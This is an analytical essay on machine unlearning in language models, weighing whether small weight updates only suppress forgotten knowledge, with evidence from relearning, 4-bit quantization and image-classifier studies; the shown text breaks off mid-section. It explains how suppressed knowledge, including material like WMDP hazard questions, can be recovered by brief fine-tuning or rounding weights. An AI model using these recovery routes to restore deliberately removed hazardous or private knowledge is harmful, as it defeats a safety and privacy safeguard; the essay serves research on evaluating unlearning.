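# Do small weight changes mean that a language model has forgotten only superficially?

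## What do "superficial forgetting" and "small weight change" mean?

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose chosen parts of what it has learned without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's data protection rules give people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company may already have trained a model on that data when someone asks. Developers have since used the same methods to try to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in separate records that an engineer could delete. Most unlearning methods adjust those numbers again.

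Many methods for making a language model forget change its weights very little. Some researchers infer that the knowledge must still be there and that the forgetting is superficial. Whether this inference is sound depends on what "superficial" and "small" mean, and people use both words in more than one sense.

### One author to forget

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors who do not exist, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them a little further, on all 4,000 pairs. One of the invented authors is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. Nobody had written about her before, so whatever a model has learned about her comes from her 20 pairs. Suppose the developer now has to make the model forget her.

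The 20 pairs about Montenegro are the forget set, and the other 3,980 pairs are the retain set. The original model is the one fine-tuned on all 4,000. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retrained reference is the model the developer would get by fine-tuning the same starting model in the same way on the retain set alone. It was never trained on the pairs about Montenegro, so it shows how a model behaves when it hasn't learned about her.

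A model that is ignorant in this sense can still get some answers right. Historical fiction is a common genre, so the retrained reference may well guess it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a retrained model can get some forget-set items right by generalizing from other data, so it is not a failure of unlearning if an unlearned model gets the same items right. Unlearning has to remove the additional knowledge that exists only because the model trained on the forget set.

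The formal definition they review states this in terms of probability. Training runs with different random seeds end in different weights, so the definition compares distributions over weights rather than single models. For any set R of possible weight settings, the probability that retraining produces weights in R must be at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus δ, and the same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure produced them.

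Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition covers only one of two things people call unlearning, which is undoing the influence of particular examples. They propose calling this "untraining". Someone who wants a model to lose a whole concept needs a different reference, a model that never saw any example of the concept, including the many examples outside the forget set. The two references are the same for Montenegro, because the forget set contains everything the model read about her. They differ for knowledge of dangerous viruses, where a model can match one reference while falling well short of the other.

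### Suppression and removal

When an unlearned model stops naming Montenegro's genre, the knowledge has been either suppressed or removed. If it was suppressed, the model no longer expresses it, but the weights still hold it in recoverable form. If it was removed, it is no easier to get from the model than from the retrained reference. "Recoverable" means recoverable with less effort than from the reference, because any model can be taught a fact it lacks.

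Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, describe a test for removal that can be run on models small enough to retrain. They divide the forget set into two parts and fine-tune the unlearned model on the retain set plus one part. They do the same to the retrained reference, then compare the two models' accuracy on the part held back. An ideal unlearned model scores no higher than the reference. In Montenegro's case, one might fine-tune both models on ten of her pairs and ask them the other ten questions. The reference will improve somewhat, because ten facts about an author help it guess the rest, and the unlearned model should improve no more than that.

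Some papers don't make this comparison. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible when brief further training brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level. In one of its settings, the further training uses the forget set itself. A retrained model might recover just as well from that training, so recovery would not by itself show that any information had survived unlearning. *UNO* (2025), which studies image generators, addresses this problem by dividing the change that a relearning attack produces in the unlearned model by the change that the same attack produces in a retrained one. A ratio well above one suggests that information remained after unlearning.

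Xu and colleagues also use the phrase "superficial forgetting", for cases where test scores fall but the network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that a text produces inside it, stay largely intact. Strictly, their usage describes the inside of the network, whereas suppression concerns what someone can recover. A representation can survive even if no one can recover the fact from it. Because the worry is that the knowledge will return, the useful meaning of "superficial" is suppression.

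Two surveys distinguish superficial from real forgetting differently. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether the designer intended to remove the knowledge or only to restrict what the model outputs. This helps in choosing a method, but a method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it, and the reverse can't be ruled out in advance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths: behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation (the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery may still be possible) and true forgetting. Attenuation should be grouped with suppression wherever partial recovery is still easier than it is from the retrained reference.

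Successful unlearning also requires more than removal in this sense. Replacing every weight with a random number would remove the model's knowledge of Montenegro, but also its ability to use English. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore add that an ideal method must not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary test data.

It is also not enough for the unlearned model to answer like the reference. TOFU measures forgetting with the ratio between the probability a model assigns to false answers and the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for each forget-set question, for both the unlearned model and the reference, and use a statistical test to compare the two sets of values. If the test finds no significant difference, the forgetting counts as good. This is stricter than checking for wrong answers, because it can detect a model that doesn't answer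 but still assigns the true answer a higher probability than false ones. But it tests the model only as it stands, not how it would respond to further training.

To check whether the knowledge remains in the model, researchers use tests that look beyond its ordinary answers. In relearning tests, they briefly train the unlearned model further to see whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it anew. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) does this with small amounts of public text that need not contain the forgotten passages. Other tests try to extract the knowledge from the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In a related approach, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) examines whether the arrangement of those activations indicates how recoverable a concept remains. Researchers also use quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision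 by rounding it to a coarse grid, and check whether the forgotten answers come back.

### Methods and benchmarks

Five methods recur in the evidence. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, minimizes L(retain) − L(forget), which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

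Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget-set answers less probable, but it compares their current probability with their probability under the original model. If r is the ratio of the current probability to the original one, Ren and colleagues' formula implies that each example's push under NPO equals its push under gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a setting that the developer chooses. The two methods push equally hard at the start, when r is 1, but NPO's push weakens relative to gradient ascent's as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, once an answer is a hundred times less probable than it was originally, NPO's push is about 2 per cent of gradient ascent's.

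Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that forget-set text produces internal activations close to a random vector. Pruning sets some weights to zero. A developer may choose weights that an analysis has tied to the forget set, or pick them at random. Siddiqui and colleagues include a baseline that zeroes a random 20 per cent of the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO as intended for removal, and RMU and pruning as intended for suppression.

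The main difference between the benchmarks is that TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained reference, a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, and WMDP does not. In TOFU, a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors. MUSE uses real text instead, with news articles in one version and books in the other. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes one MUSE measure, which scores how much the wording of the model's answers to 100 questions about the forget set overlaps with that of the correct answers. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in an attack. The score indicates how much of that knowledge a model can still use after unlearning.

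WMDP has no reference model retrained without the knowledge being tested. A model learns its biology from the vast general text used in its initial training. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that fully retraining a large model is generally infeasible and that outsiders often can't access the training data. Evidence from WMDP can therefore show that knowledge came back quickly, but not how that speed compares with that of a model that never had the knowledge, which is the comparison the definition of removal requires.

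### Measuring the size of a change

The weight update is the unlearned model's weights minus the original model's weights, calculated weight by weight. Researchers describe its size in several ways.

The most common measure of weight change is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. The relative distance divides this by the square root of the sum of the squared original weights, so 0.01 means that the update is 1 per cent of the size of the original weights. Other measures are the largest change to any single weight and the number of weights that changed. An update that changes few weights is called sparse.

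Rank is a different kind of measure, which counts the independent directions in the update to a single weight matrix. A rank-one update is a column vector times a row vector, so its rows are all multiples of that row vector. Some editing methods use such updates to rewrite a single fact.

These measures can disagree completely. Take a network layer whose weights form a matrix with rows (7, 1) and (1, 7). The squares of its entries add up to 100, so its length is 10. Here are three updates to it:

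| Update (rows) | L2 distance | Relative distance | Largest single change | Weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0), (0, 0) | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| B: (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| C: (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 |

All three updates move the layer's weights by the same distance. Update A is sparse and the other two are not, while C has twice the rank of A and B. They also change the layer's outputs differently. For the input (1, −1), update B adds 1 − 1 = 0 to each output, so the outputs don't change. For the input (1, 1), B adds 2 to each output. Update C adds 2 to one output for the first input and 2 to the other output for the second. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes the L2 distance on related grounds, because it measures how far the weights move but not which weights move.

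Whether a weight change counts as small depends on the measure, and the measures differ much more at the scale of a real model. If each of 7 billion weights changes by 0.00001, the L2 distance is about 0.84, the same as if one weight had changed by 0.84 and the rest had not changed at all. A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be specified with only 8,192 numbers, yet it can change all 16.8 million entries, and by any amount.

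### Four claims

The formal definition of unlearning does not mention the size of the update. It compares where the unlearned model ends up with where retraining would have ended up, and the original weights come in only as the place from which the method starts. Any link between a small update and superficial forgetting is therefore a substantive claim that needs evidence. In practice people run four such claims together:

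Claim 1: If an unlearning method changes the weights only a little, the knowledge is suppressed and not removed.

Claim 2: Removal needs a large change to the weights.

Claim 3: If a method changes the weights a lot, the knowledge is removed.

Claim 4: Across methods, the unlearned models that lie farther from the original model tend to resist relearning better.

Claim 1, the inference at issue, is universal, so one counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a model whose update is small but from which the forgotten knowledge is no easier to recover than from the retrained reference. The update must be small by the measure used in the claim. A rank-one counterexample with a large L2 distance would refute claim 1 if "small" means low rank, but not if it means a small distance. One could instead claim that a small change makes suppression likely, but this is a weaker claim,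 and its truth depends on which methods people use.

Claim 2 restates claim 1. In every model that has stopped expressing the knowledge, the knowledge has been either suppressed or removed. If every small weight change in these models only suppresses the knowledge, then any change that removes it must be one that is not small. Anything that refutes claim 1 therefore also refutes claim 2, and evidence for one is not independent support for the other.

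Claim 3 does not follow from claim 1 or claim 2, because removal could need a large change without a large change being enough. A single model would refute claim 3 if its weights had moved far from the original's and the knowledge were still easier to recover from it than from the retrained reference. Xu and colleagues come close to asserting claims 1 and 3 together in their theoretical discussion, where they say that small or localized changes leave the internal representations recoverable, and that large changes spread over many layers make the loss permanent. But the permanent loss they describe includes a collapse in performance on the retain set, so it is quite different from removing only the knowledge of one author.

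Siddiqui and colleagues proposed Claim 4 for image classifiers. It is a statistical claim about a collection of methods, so a single exception cannot refute it. It would fail if the correlation vanished in a broader collection of methods and models, or in language models in particular. It would also fail, more subtly, if the correlation disappeared among methods that do equal damage to the rest of the model, because distance would then be a proxy for damage.

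Claims 1 and 4 can each be true without the other, so claim 4 is not simply a measured version of claim 1. If nine out of ten methods resist relearning in strict proportion to how far they move the weights, while the tenth barely moves them and removes the knowledge completely, the correlation could stay positive, but claim 1 would be false. If all ten make small changes and only suppress the knowledge, and their resistance varies for reasons unrelated to distance, claim 1 is true and claim 4 is false.

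## Why would a small change leave the knowledge in place?

Small changes to some of a model's weights can greatly change its answers. An unlearning method can therefore stop a model from giving an answer while changing little of what produced it. This is the best reason to believe claim 1, that a small weight change only suppresses knowledge. Researchers have tested the idea by briefly retraining unlearned models and rounding their weights.

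### A small change near the output

Suppose that the original model is about to name Carmen Montenegro's genre. Its last layer gives each possible next word a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations reaching that layer, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. In this invented example, there are 4,096 activations, each equal to 1 or −1, and the right word has a probability of 0.9. An unlearning method moves each of the 4,096 weights behind that word's score by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by about 4.1, which divides the odds of the right word by about 60, so its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.13. The L2 distance between the old and new weights is only 0.064. The earlier layers have not changed, so the same activations still reach the last layer, and someone could restore the answer by adjusting a single row of weights.

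Xu and colleagues give the general form of this argument. Let δ be the weight update and let g be the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which lists how fast that log-probability changes as each weight changes. Then

log p(answer, new weights) ≈ log p(answer, old weights) + g · δ.

Even a small weight change δ can make g · δ large if it points in a direction where the gradient g is steep. Some researchers argue that such an update in the final layers can sharply reduce accuracy while leaving the deeper representations intact.

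For larger updates, Xu and colleagues expand the change in the network's output into terms that involve one layer's update, terms that involve two layers' updates, and so on. They expect large updates to do lasting damage because these interactions between layers accumulate. As a rough calculation, assume that the update to each of 32 layers is 0.1 per cent of that layer's size, and that no layer amplifies the changes it receives. The 32 single-layer terms then come to at most about 3 per cent of the output, and the 496 pairs of layers add only about 0.05 per cent. If each update is 10 per cent of its layer's size, the pairs can contribute more than the single layers do.

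All this shows that a small change can be enough to suppress a fact. Claim 1 also requires that a small change can't be enough to remove one, which doesn't follow. If a model held a fact in a few weights and nowhere else, a small update to those weights might remove the fact as efficiently as an update to the last layer hides it. Claim 1 therefore needs the further premise that models store facts so widely or redundantly that removing one takes a large change.

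A weaker conclusion doesn't need that premise. Gradient ascent and NPO train a model only to make the forget-set answers less probable, and many versions add a retain penalty, which discourages changes that affect other text. Once the answers are improbable, nothing in this training pushes the model to remove whatever made them probable. The small updates these methods find might therefore usually suppress knowledge, even if other updates of the same size could remove it.

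### Relearning after one request and after a hundred

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the openly available models Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 6 and 7 billion weights. They trained Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. The six main methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set (a KL penalty); gradient difference; and training on random labels. They also tested four other methods, including RMU, to check whether the pattern was more general.

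They varied the number of forgetting requests and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Some runs used one request, at learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.000006. Others used 6 to 100 requests in succession, at rates up to 0.00003. They then briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on no more text than the forget set contained. They classified the outcomes by whether accuracy on the forget set came back and whether unlearning had also damaged performance on the retain set.

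After a single unlearning request, the forgetting was mild and easy to reverse. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent with the KL penalty lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 71.0 per cent, and relearning brought it back to about 77. The arrangement of the model's activations hardly changed at any stage.

A hundred requests had a much larger effect. These figures are for plain gradient ascent on Yi-6B, whose original accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. The last column shows how far the average activations on forget-set text had drifted, before relearning, from the original model's.

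| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned | Drift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8, then 80.8 | 14.4, then 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 | 133.2 |

All three models had poor accuracy after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely with relearning. The drift in activations distinguished these two from the third before relearning began. The retain-set results are especially good evidence that some knowledge had survived unlearning. At the middle learning rate, retain-set accuracy rose from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent, even though the relearning used only the forget set.

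The recovery on the forget set itself is harder to interpret. At the two lower learning rates, all six methods ended with accuracies of 80.0 to 83.8 per cent, above the original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations. A simpler possibility is that relearning taught the model some of the forget set from scratch.

At the highest learning rate, forget-set accuracy did not return to its original level for any of the six methods, after either 6 or 100 requests. Retain-set accuracy also stayed 4 to 64 percentage points below its original level in all 12 cases. So lasting forgetting always came with some general damage, though much less for some methods than for others. Xu and colleagues set no numerical threshold between their categories, and they count NPO after 6 requests as reversible even though its forget-set accuracy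 stayed at about 71 per cent.

Failure to recover also does not always mean that the knowledge was gone. After 6 requests at the highest learning rate, the model unlearned with gradient difference still scored 77.0 per cent on the forget set, but after relearning it scored 61.6 per cent. The relearning itself must have caused this drop, because the model was still giving the answers just before it. Some of the other apparently permanent losses at this learning rate may have the same cause.

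Xu and colleagues found one possible case of lasting forgetting without general collapse. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. After 50 requests at a learning rate of 0.00004, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 31.5. They are right to be cautious in calling this "seemingly irreversible", because retain-set accuracy was still 12 points down at the end and the relearning used unrelated text, whereas in the main runs a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The result is also a problem for measuring the size of a change by the number of weights changed, because the method that best resisted recovery updated only selected weights.

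These experiments support the weaker conclusion that the small updates produced by common methods tend to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. They don't establish claim 1, partly because they use learning rate and number of requests as proxies for the size of the weight update, and general damage to the model is what increased with both.

### Why rounding might undo an update

Quantization provides a more direct argument, because the size of the update is part of the proposed mechanism. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlearning typically uses very small learning rates. MUSE uses 0.00001 and TOFU uses that or less, while the initial training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model peaked at 0.0003. Most methods also add a retain penalty, which further limits how far the weights move. The old and new weights may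 therefore be so close that coarse rounding gives both the same value. The rounded unlearned model would then be almost the same as the rounded original, which still has most of the knowledge.

Their rounding rule, for a block of weights stored in N bits, is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. At 4 bits the step Δ is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, dividing by the step gives 5.2 and 5.3. Both round to 5, so both weights become 0.5 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625, and the same two weights become distinct values, 0.51875 and 0.53125. If the explanation is right, forgotten knowledge should return at 4 bits but not at 8.

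Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE and found that rounding the weights to 4 bits restored much of the knowledge the models were supposed to forget. Across the methods with a retain penalty, the unlearned models kept an average of 21 per cent of that knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. At 8 bits the results were close to those at full precision. Two more elaborate 4-bit techniques, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, gave results similar to those of simple rounding.

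On the books version of MUSE, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels. These scores show how closely its continuations of passages from the novels match the real text:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
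| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row makes this better evidence of suppression than the relearning experiments. Rounding adds no information about the novels, and it barely changed the retrained reference's score, but it raised the scores of three of the unlearned models to around five times the reference's. Whatever the reason, these three models had only suppressed the text of the novels.

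Gradient difference used the same learning rate as the other methods and ended only slightly above the reference on this measure, but it did worse on questions about the books, scoring 33.7 against the reference's 24.1. Gradient ascent alone stayed at zero, but it had also lost everything the retain-set questions tested.

### Does a small update really vanish?

A weight change smaller than the rounding step can still show up after rounding, so Zhang and colleagues aren't quite right that a change must exceed the step to do so. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.549 to 0.551 goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after rounding. Rounding turns a change of 0.002 into one of 0.1, fifty times larger.

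The following derivation, which isn't from their paper, shows that rounding can preserve the average weight change. Suppose weights are spread evenly within their rounding intervals, and unlearning raises each by an amount d, smaller than the rounding step Δ. A fraction d/Δ of them cross the upper boundary, and each of those moves by a whole step, so the average movement after rounding is (d/Δ) × Δ = d, the same as before rounding. For example, if a hundred weights are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 and each rises by 0.01, ninety still round to 0.5 and ten now round to 0.6, so the average rounded weight also rises by 0.01.

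Rounding therefore turns a small shift in every weight into a large shift in a few, which preserves the average shift but adds noise. In the last-layer example, where 4,096 weights each moved by 0.001, a 4-bit step of 0.1 would leave about 99 per cent of the rounded weights unchanged. But the score of the right word would still fall by about 4.1, give or take 0.6, and the answer would remain suppressed. If each weight had moved by only 0.00001, the expected fall would be 0.04 and the noise 0.06, so the effect on that score would be lost. Whether the effect survives depends on how many weights cross a rounding boundary and push the output the same way. That number can be large even when each weight changes very little.

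Measurements from a real model are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) used gradient difference to make a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget MUSE's news articles. The average weight moved by about 0.00003, the largest change was 0.0165, and 83 per cent of the weights didn't change at all. The gap between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.268, and more than 99.9 per cent of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. Mishra and Mehreen take this as evidence that rounding cancels the update.

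Yet by the derivation, about one weight in 9,000 should cross a rounding boundary. That is almost 800,000 weights, each moving by 0.268, which would make the L2 distance between the two rounded models about 236. Before rounding, the distance was at most 59, based on the average and maximum changes. So the rounded models could agree on nearly every weight and still be farther apart than the unrounded ones. The true number of crossings may be well below 800,000, because trained weights cluster near zero and few of them lie near a boundary when the step is this coarse. Even so, a high proportion of matching weights doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

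Another difficulty is that a small learning rate doesn't by itself make an update disappear at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues used MUSE's own models, which had learned the novels through fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that the unlearning runs used. Rounding did not erase what the original model had learned. It scored 85.3 after rounding, while the rounded reference model, which had never been trained on the novels, scored 13.6. Fine-tuning also covered the retain set, so it may have moved the weights farther than unlearning did, but it remains to be explained why the effects of fine-tuning survived rounding and those of unlearning did not.

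### Updates that survive rounding

If small updates leave the knowledge in place, larger or more concentrated ones should remove it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SURE, a method that raises the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 but updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget-set gradients. On the novels, SURE cut the 4-bit score for gradient ascent with the KL penalty from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the reference. But it sometimes severely damaged the rest of the model. When they combined SURE with gradient difference, the model's score on a test of general factual knowledge dropped from 6.7 to zero.

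In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) limit the rank of the update instead. They freeze the original weights W and learn two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the new weights are W + (α/r)BA. The rank is at most r, which they set between 16 and 128, and α scales the update. This restriction lets them use learning rates of 0.0001 and above without ruining the model. They add the update to the original weights before rounding, so rounding can still erase it, as it can any other update. On the books version of MUSE, the method raised the 4-bit retain-set score of NPO with retain-set training from 50.2 to 58.1. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, it moved a measure of privacy leakage from −25.7 to −5.9, where zero means that an attacker can detect the forget-set text no better than in the retrained reference.

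This update has low rank, but it is designed to change individual weights by a large amount. It therefore supports the view that large weight changes protect an update from rounding, and it is evidence against inferring from low rank that forgetting is fragile.

A third approach restricts the update to a few layers. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, divide each layer's forget-set gradient by its retain-set gradient and update only the layers with the highest ratios. In one comparison on a 7-billion-weight model, this meant training about 7 million weights. They also tested rounding on a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had to forget facts from TOFU. They scored how much of the forgotten text the model still reproduced on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.8. Their method scored 1.24 at full precision, 2.04 at 8 bits and 2.44 at 4 bits,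 while NPO with retain-set training scored 2.06, 3.12 and 3.68.

The layer-selective method ended lower, but in both cases about two thirds of the rise had already happened at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change at that precision, as their explanation predicts. The models and data differ, so this doesn't refute them, but the sharp divide between 8 and 4 bits may not be general.

Mishra and Mehreen instead train the unlearned model so that its output scores on forget-set examples differ from the original model's by at least half a rounding step. They report that forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding, and they argue that this gap in the scores guarantees weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. The gap doesn't guarantee this, because in the last-layer example a score moved by 4.1 although no weight moved by more than 0.001. If their method works, it must be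 for a different reason.

### Size or sharpness?

Rounding also moves the weights that unlearning hardly changed. When it turns 0.53 into 0.5, it moves the weight by 0.03, three times as far as unlearning did. So we can think of quantization as a disturbance to the whole unlearned model, and ask why it undoes the forgetting but leaves the knowledge in place.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, put this down to sharpness. They write the effect of rounding on the unlearning loss as

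L(rounded) ≈ L(unrounded) + g · e + ½ eᵀHe,

where e is the rounding error, g is the gradient and H records the curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes. In a sharply curved region, even a small error can move the model out of the narrow zone in which it forgets. They plotted the two losses around a model unlearned on MUSE's news articles and found the forget loss much sharper than the retain loss. The plot covers only two random directions among billions, so it is an illustration more than a measurement. On the same data, they report that the unlearned models retained about 13 per cent of the original's knowledge at full precision and 54 per cent at 4 bits.

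They also offer a one-dimensional model in which the retain loss and the forget loss are parabolas with curvatures R and F, whose lowest points are a distance D apart. Unlearning minimizes the retain loss minus λ times the forget loss. At the solution, the slope of the forget loss is RFD / (R − λF), and a steeper slope means that a rounding error changes the forget loss more. With R = 2 and λ = D = 1, raising F from 0.5 to 1.5 raises this slope from 0.67 to 6. Solving for the position shows that the solution also moves from 0.33 to 3 units away from the bottom of the retain loss. In this toy model, the more fragile forgetting goes with the larger move, which is the opposite of what the size explanation predicts, though real networks are far more complicated.

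To address curvature, they round the most sensitive weights while computing the forget loss during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. On the novels, this step alone cut the 4-bit score for gradient ascent with the KL penalty from 75.6 to 6.2. The retain-set score fell from 51.3 to 32.2, near the model's score of 33.7 before rounding. They add layer selection to improve the balance between forgetting and retention.

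The success of this remedy is consistent with both explanations. Training on rounded weights flattens the loss, as intended, but it also directly favors updates that carry weights across rounding boundaries. Similarly, SURE's higher learning rate could lead training to a flatter region as well as a more distant one. A clean test would compare unlearned models at equal L2 distance from the original but with different sharpness, and then models of equal sharpness at different distances. Another test would add random noise as large as the rounding error. If noise restored knowledge of the novels as readily as rounding did, the main cause couldn't be that the original and unlearned weights round to the same values.

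Until someone runs such tests, sharpness seems to explain better than size why rounding undid the forgetting, since it also explains why the novels survived the same rounding. Size probably contributes, because a larger update is harder for a given disturbance to undo. The quantization results are therefore strong evidence that several common methods only suppress knowledge, but much weaker evidence that small updates are the reason.

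### Does surviving rounding show removal?

If a model regains its knowledge when its weights are rounded, it had only suppressed that knowledge, provided that it ends up well above a retrained reference model that has also been rounded. But a model that doesn't regain its knowledge when rounded may still have it in recoverable form. Xu and colleagues tested models that had collapsed under repeated requests and found that rounding the weights (quantization), adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt all failed to restore performance, while relearning restored it.

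SURE gives another example. When it was combined with NPO and the KL penalty, the 4-bit model no longer recited the novels but could still answer questions about them as well as before. It scored 16.1 for reproducing the novels. On questions about their content, it scored 36.9, against 36.8 for the rounded original and 24.1 for the rounded reference.

Very low scores don't prove removal either. Abitante and colleagues report scores near zero on the forget set after rounding. A model that scores well below the retrained reference may have learned to avoid the subject, and rounding can't distinguish avoidance from ignorance. Ranjan and colleagues say they don't guarantee erasure, and that removing knowledge stored in several places may require updating more layers. Even if an update survives rounding, showing that the knowledge is gone would still require comparing how the model and the retrained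 reference relearn it.

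## Does distance from the original model predict whether knowledge returns?

Siddiqui and colleagues made this comparison with image classifiers and also measured how far each unlearning method had moved the weights. Their results, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, are the main evidence for claim 4, that unlearned models farther from the original tend to resist relearning better. Researchers working on language models have since challenged that claim.

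### Forgotten images that came back

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The original model trained on all the images for 300 epochs (passes through the data). Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images.

The researchers picked atypical airplanes, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Typical images are a poor test of forgetting, because a reference model retrained without them still recognizes nearly all of them. The reference model scored just under 50 per cent on the atypical airplanes.

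Three of the unlearning methods they tried brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to around the reference's level. SCRUB trains the network to depart from the original model's outputs on the forget set and match them on the retain set. Circuit Breakers does something similar to the internal activations, much like RMU in language models. Random relabeling trains the network on forget-set images with randomly chosen labels.

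The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs on the retain set alone. The three unlearned models went from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on the forgotten airplanes, while the reference did not change. Because this training included none of the forgotten images and did not improve the reference, the unlearned models must still have held the information. The experiment therefore rules out a possibility that Xu and colleagues' main relearning experiments on language models left open, that the further training had taught the forgotten material afresh.

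The result was much the same when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. But somewhat less of the knowledge returned when the networks later trained on test images they had never seen instead of the retain set, unless that training also included many of the forgotten images. Perhaps training on familiar images moves a network back towards its original state, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

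Two other tests failed to detect the surviving knowledge. One was a simple membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on an image to predict whether the model trained on it. The attack was right 51.6 per cent of the time for SCRUB and 52.2 per cent for the reference, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other test rounded the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at its unlearned level until the precision fell to about 8 bits, where the networks stopped working. Forgetting in these classifiers could therefore survive rounding but still be reversed by brief training.

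### How far the weights had moved

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the models most prone to regaining forgotten knowledge had weights too close to the original model's. They measured the L2 distance from the original weights for 12 unlearning methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Random relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, the methods after which knowledge returned most easily, had changed the weights only a little.

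Two older methods moved the weights farther and better resisted the return of knowledge. Catastrophic Forgetting fine-tunes the network on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that training doesn't maintain. L1 Sparse also fine-tunes on the retain set, but with a penalty that pushes weights towards exactly zero. Fine-tuning on the retain set without either penalty did not make the network forget.

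The paper gives no correlation coefficient. It reports distances for only this one combination of network and dataset, and each method ran once. The finding is a broad ordering among a dozen methods, so we can't use it to estimate the resistance at a given distance.

The researchers also looked at what lies between the two models. If w₀ is the original model's weights and w₁ the unlearned model's, they tested networks with the weights

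w(t) = (1 − t) w₀ + t w₁

for values of t between 0 and 1. Suppose the original and unlearned models both score 90 per cent on retained images, but the network halfway between them scores 40. The straight line between the models then crosses a region of high loss, known as a barrier. If accuracy stays near 90 all the way, there is no barrier, and the two models lie in one connected region of good solutions.

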